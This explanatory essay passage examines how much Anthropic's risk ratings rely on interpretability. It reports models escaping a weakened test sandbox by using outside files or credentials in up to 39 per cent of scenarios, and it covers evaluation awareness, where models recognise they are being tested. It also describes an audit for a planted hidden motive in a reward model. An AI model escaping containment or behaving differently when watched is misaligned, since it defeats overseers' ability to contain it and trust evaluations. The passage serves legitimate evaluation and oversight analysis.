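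Better test results are harder to interpret when models are increasingly aware that they are being tested. Anthropic ran its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The rate could have fallen because the newer models were safer or because they recognized the test.

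Awareness probably isn't the whole explanation. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores, yet Opus 5.5 used outside files or credentials in only 3.3 per cent of scenarios. But the awareness scores come from other tests, so this comparison is only suggestive. Suppressing awareness during the sandbox test itself would be more informative.

### How much the readings have counted

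Anthropic's published reasons for its risk ratings give little sign that readings of model internals have been decisive. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which is behavioural evidence. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". For Mythos 5.2, the company drew on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability, so an outsider can't easily tell how much interpretability contributed.

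These inspections can't show how many problems they missed, but tests with planted faults give a rough idea. In the reward-model audit, Anthropic found that agents with a verbalizer but no access to the training data discovered the hidden motive in only 12 to 15 per cent of runs, compared with under 3 per cent without the verbalizer.

The developer also chooses the tests, runs the tools and decides which cases to publish. Anthropic has published findings that reflect badly on its models, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The report also includes a review by Claude of the risk assessment, which provides some check on the reasoning, but Claude is itself one of the company's products.

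Outside organizations tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release: the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Testing a model doesn't require access to its activations, and METR's conclusions, as Mowshowitz quotes them in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, are about ability, such as whether the model could fully automate Anthropic's research. Some of these conclusions repeat results that Anthropic supplied. METR received an early version of the model, and Mowshowitz had the impression that METR didn't get to run many tests.

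Outsiders can examine a model's internals freely when its weights are public. Anthropic released its training code and verbalizers for several open models, which other researchers used to measure how often the verbalizers' descriptions were false. To check a reading of Mythos 5.2 the same way, an outside evaluator would need its activations and a verbalizer trained to read them.
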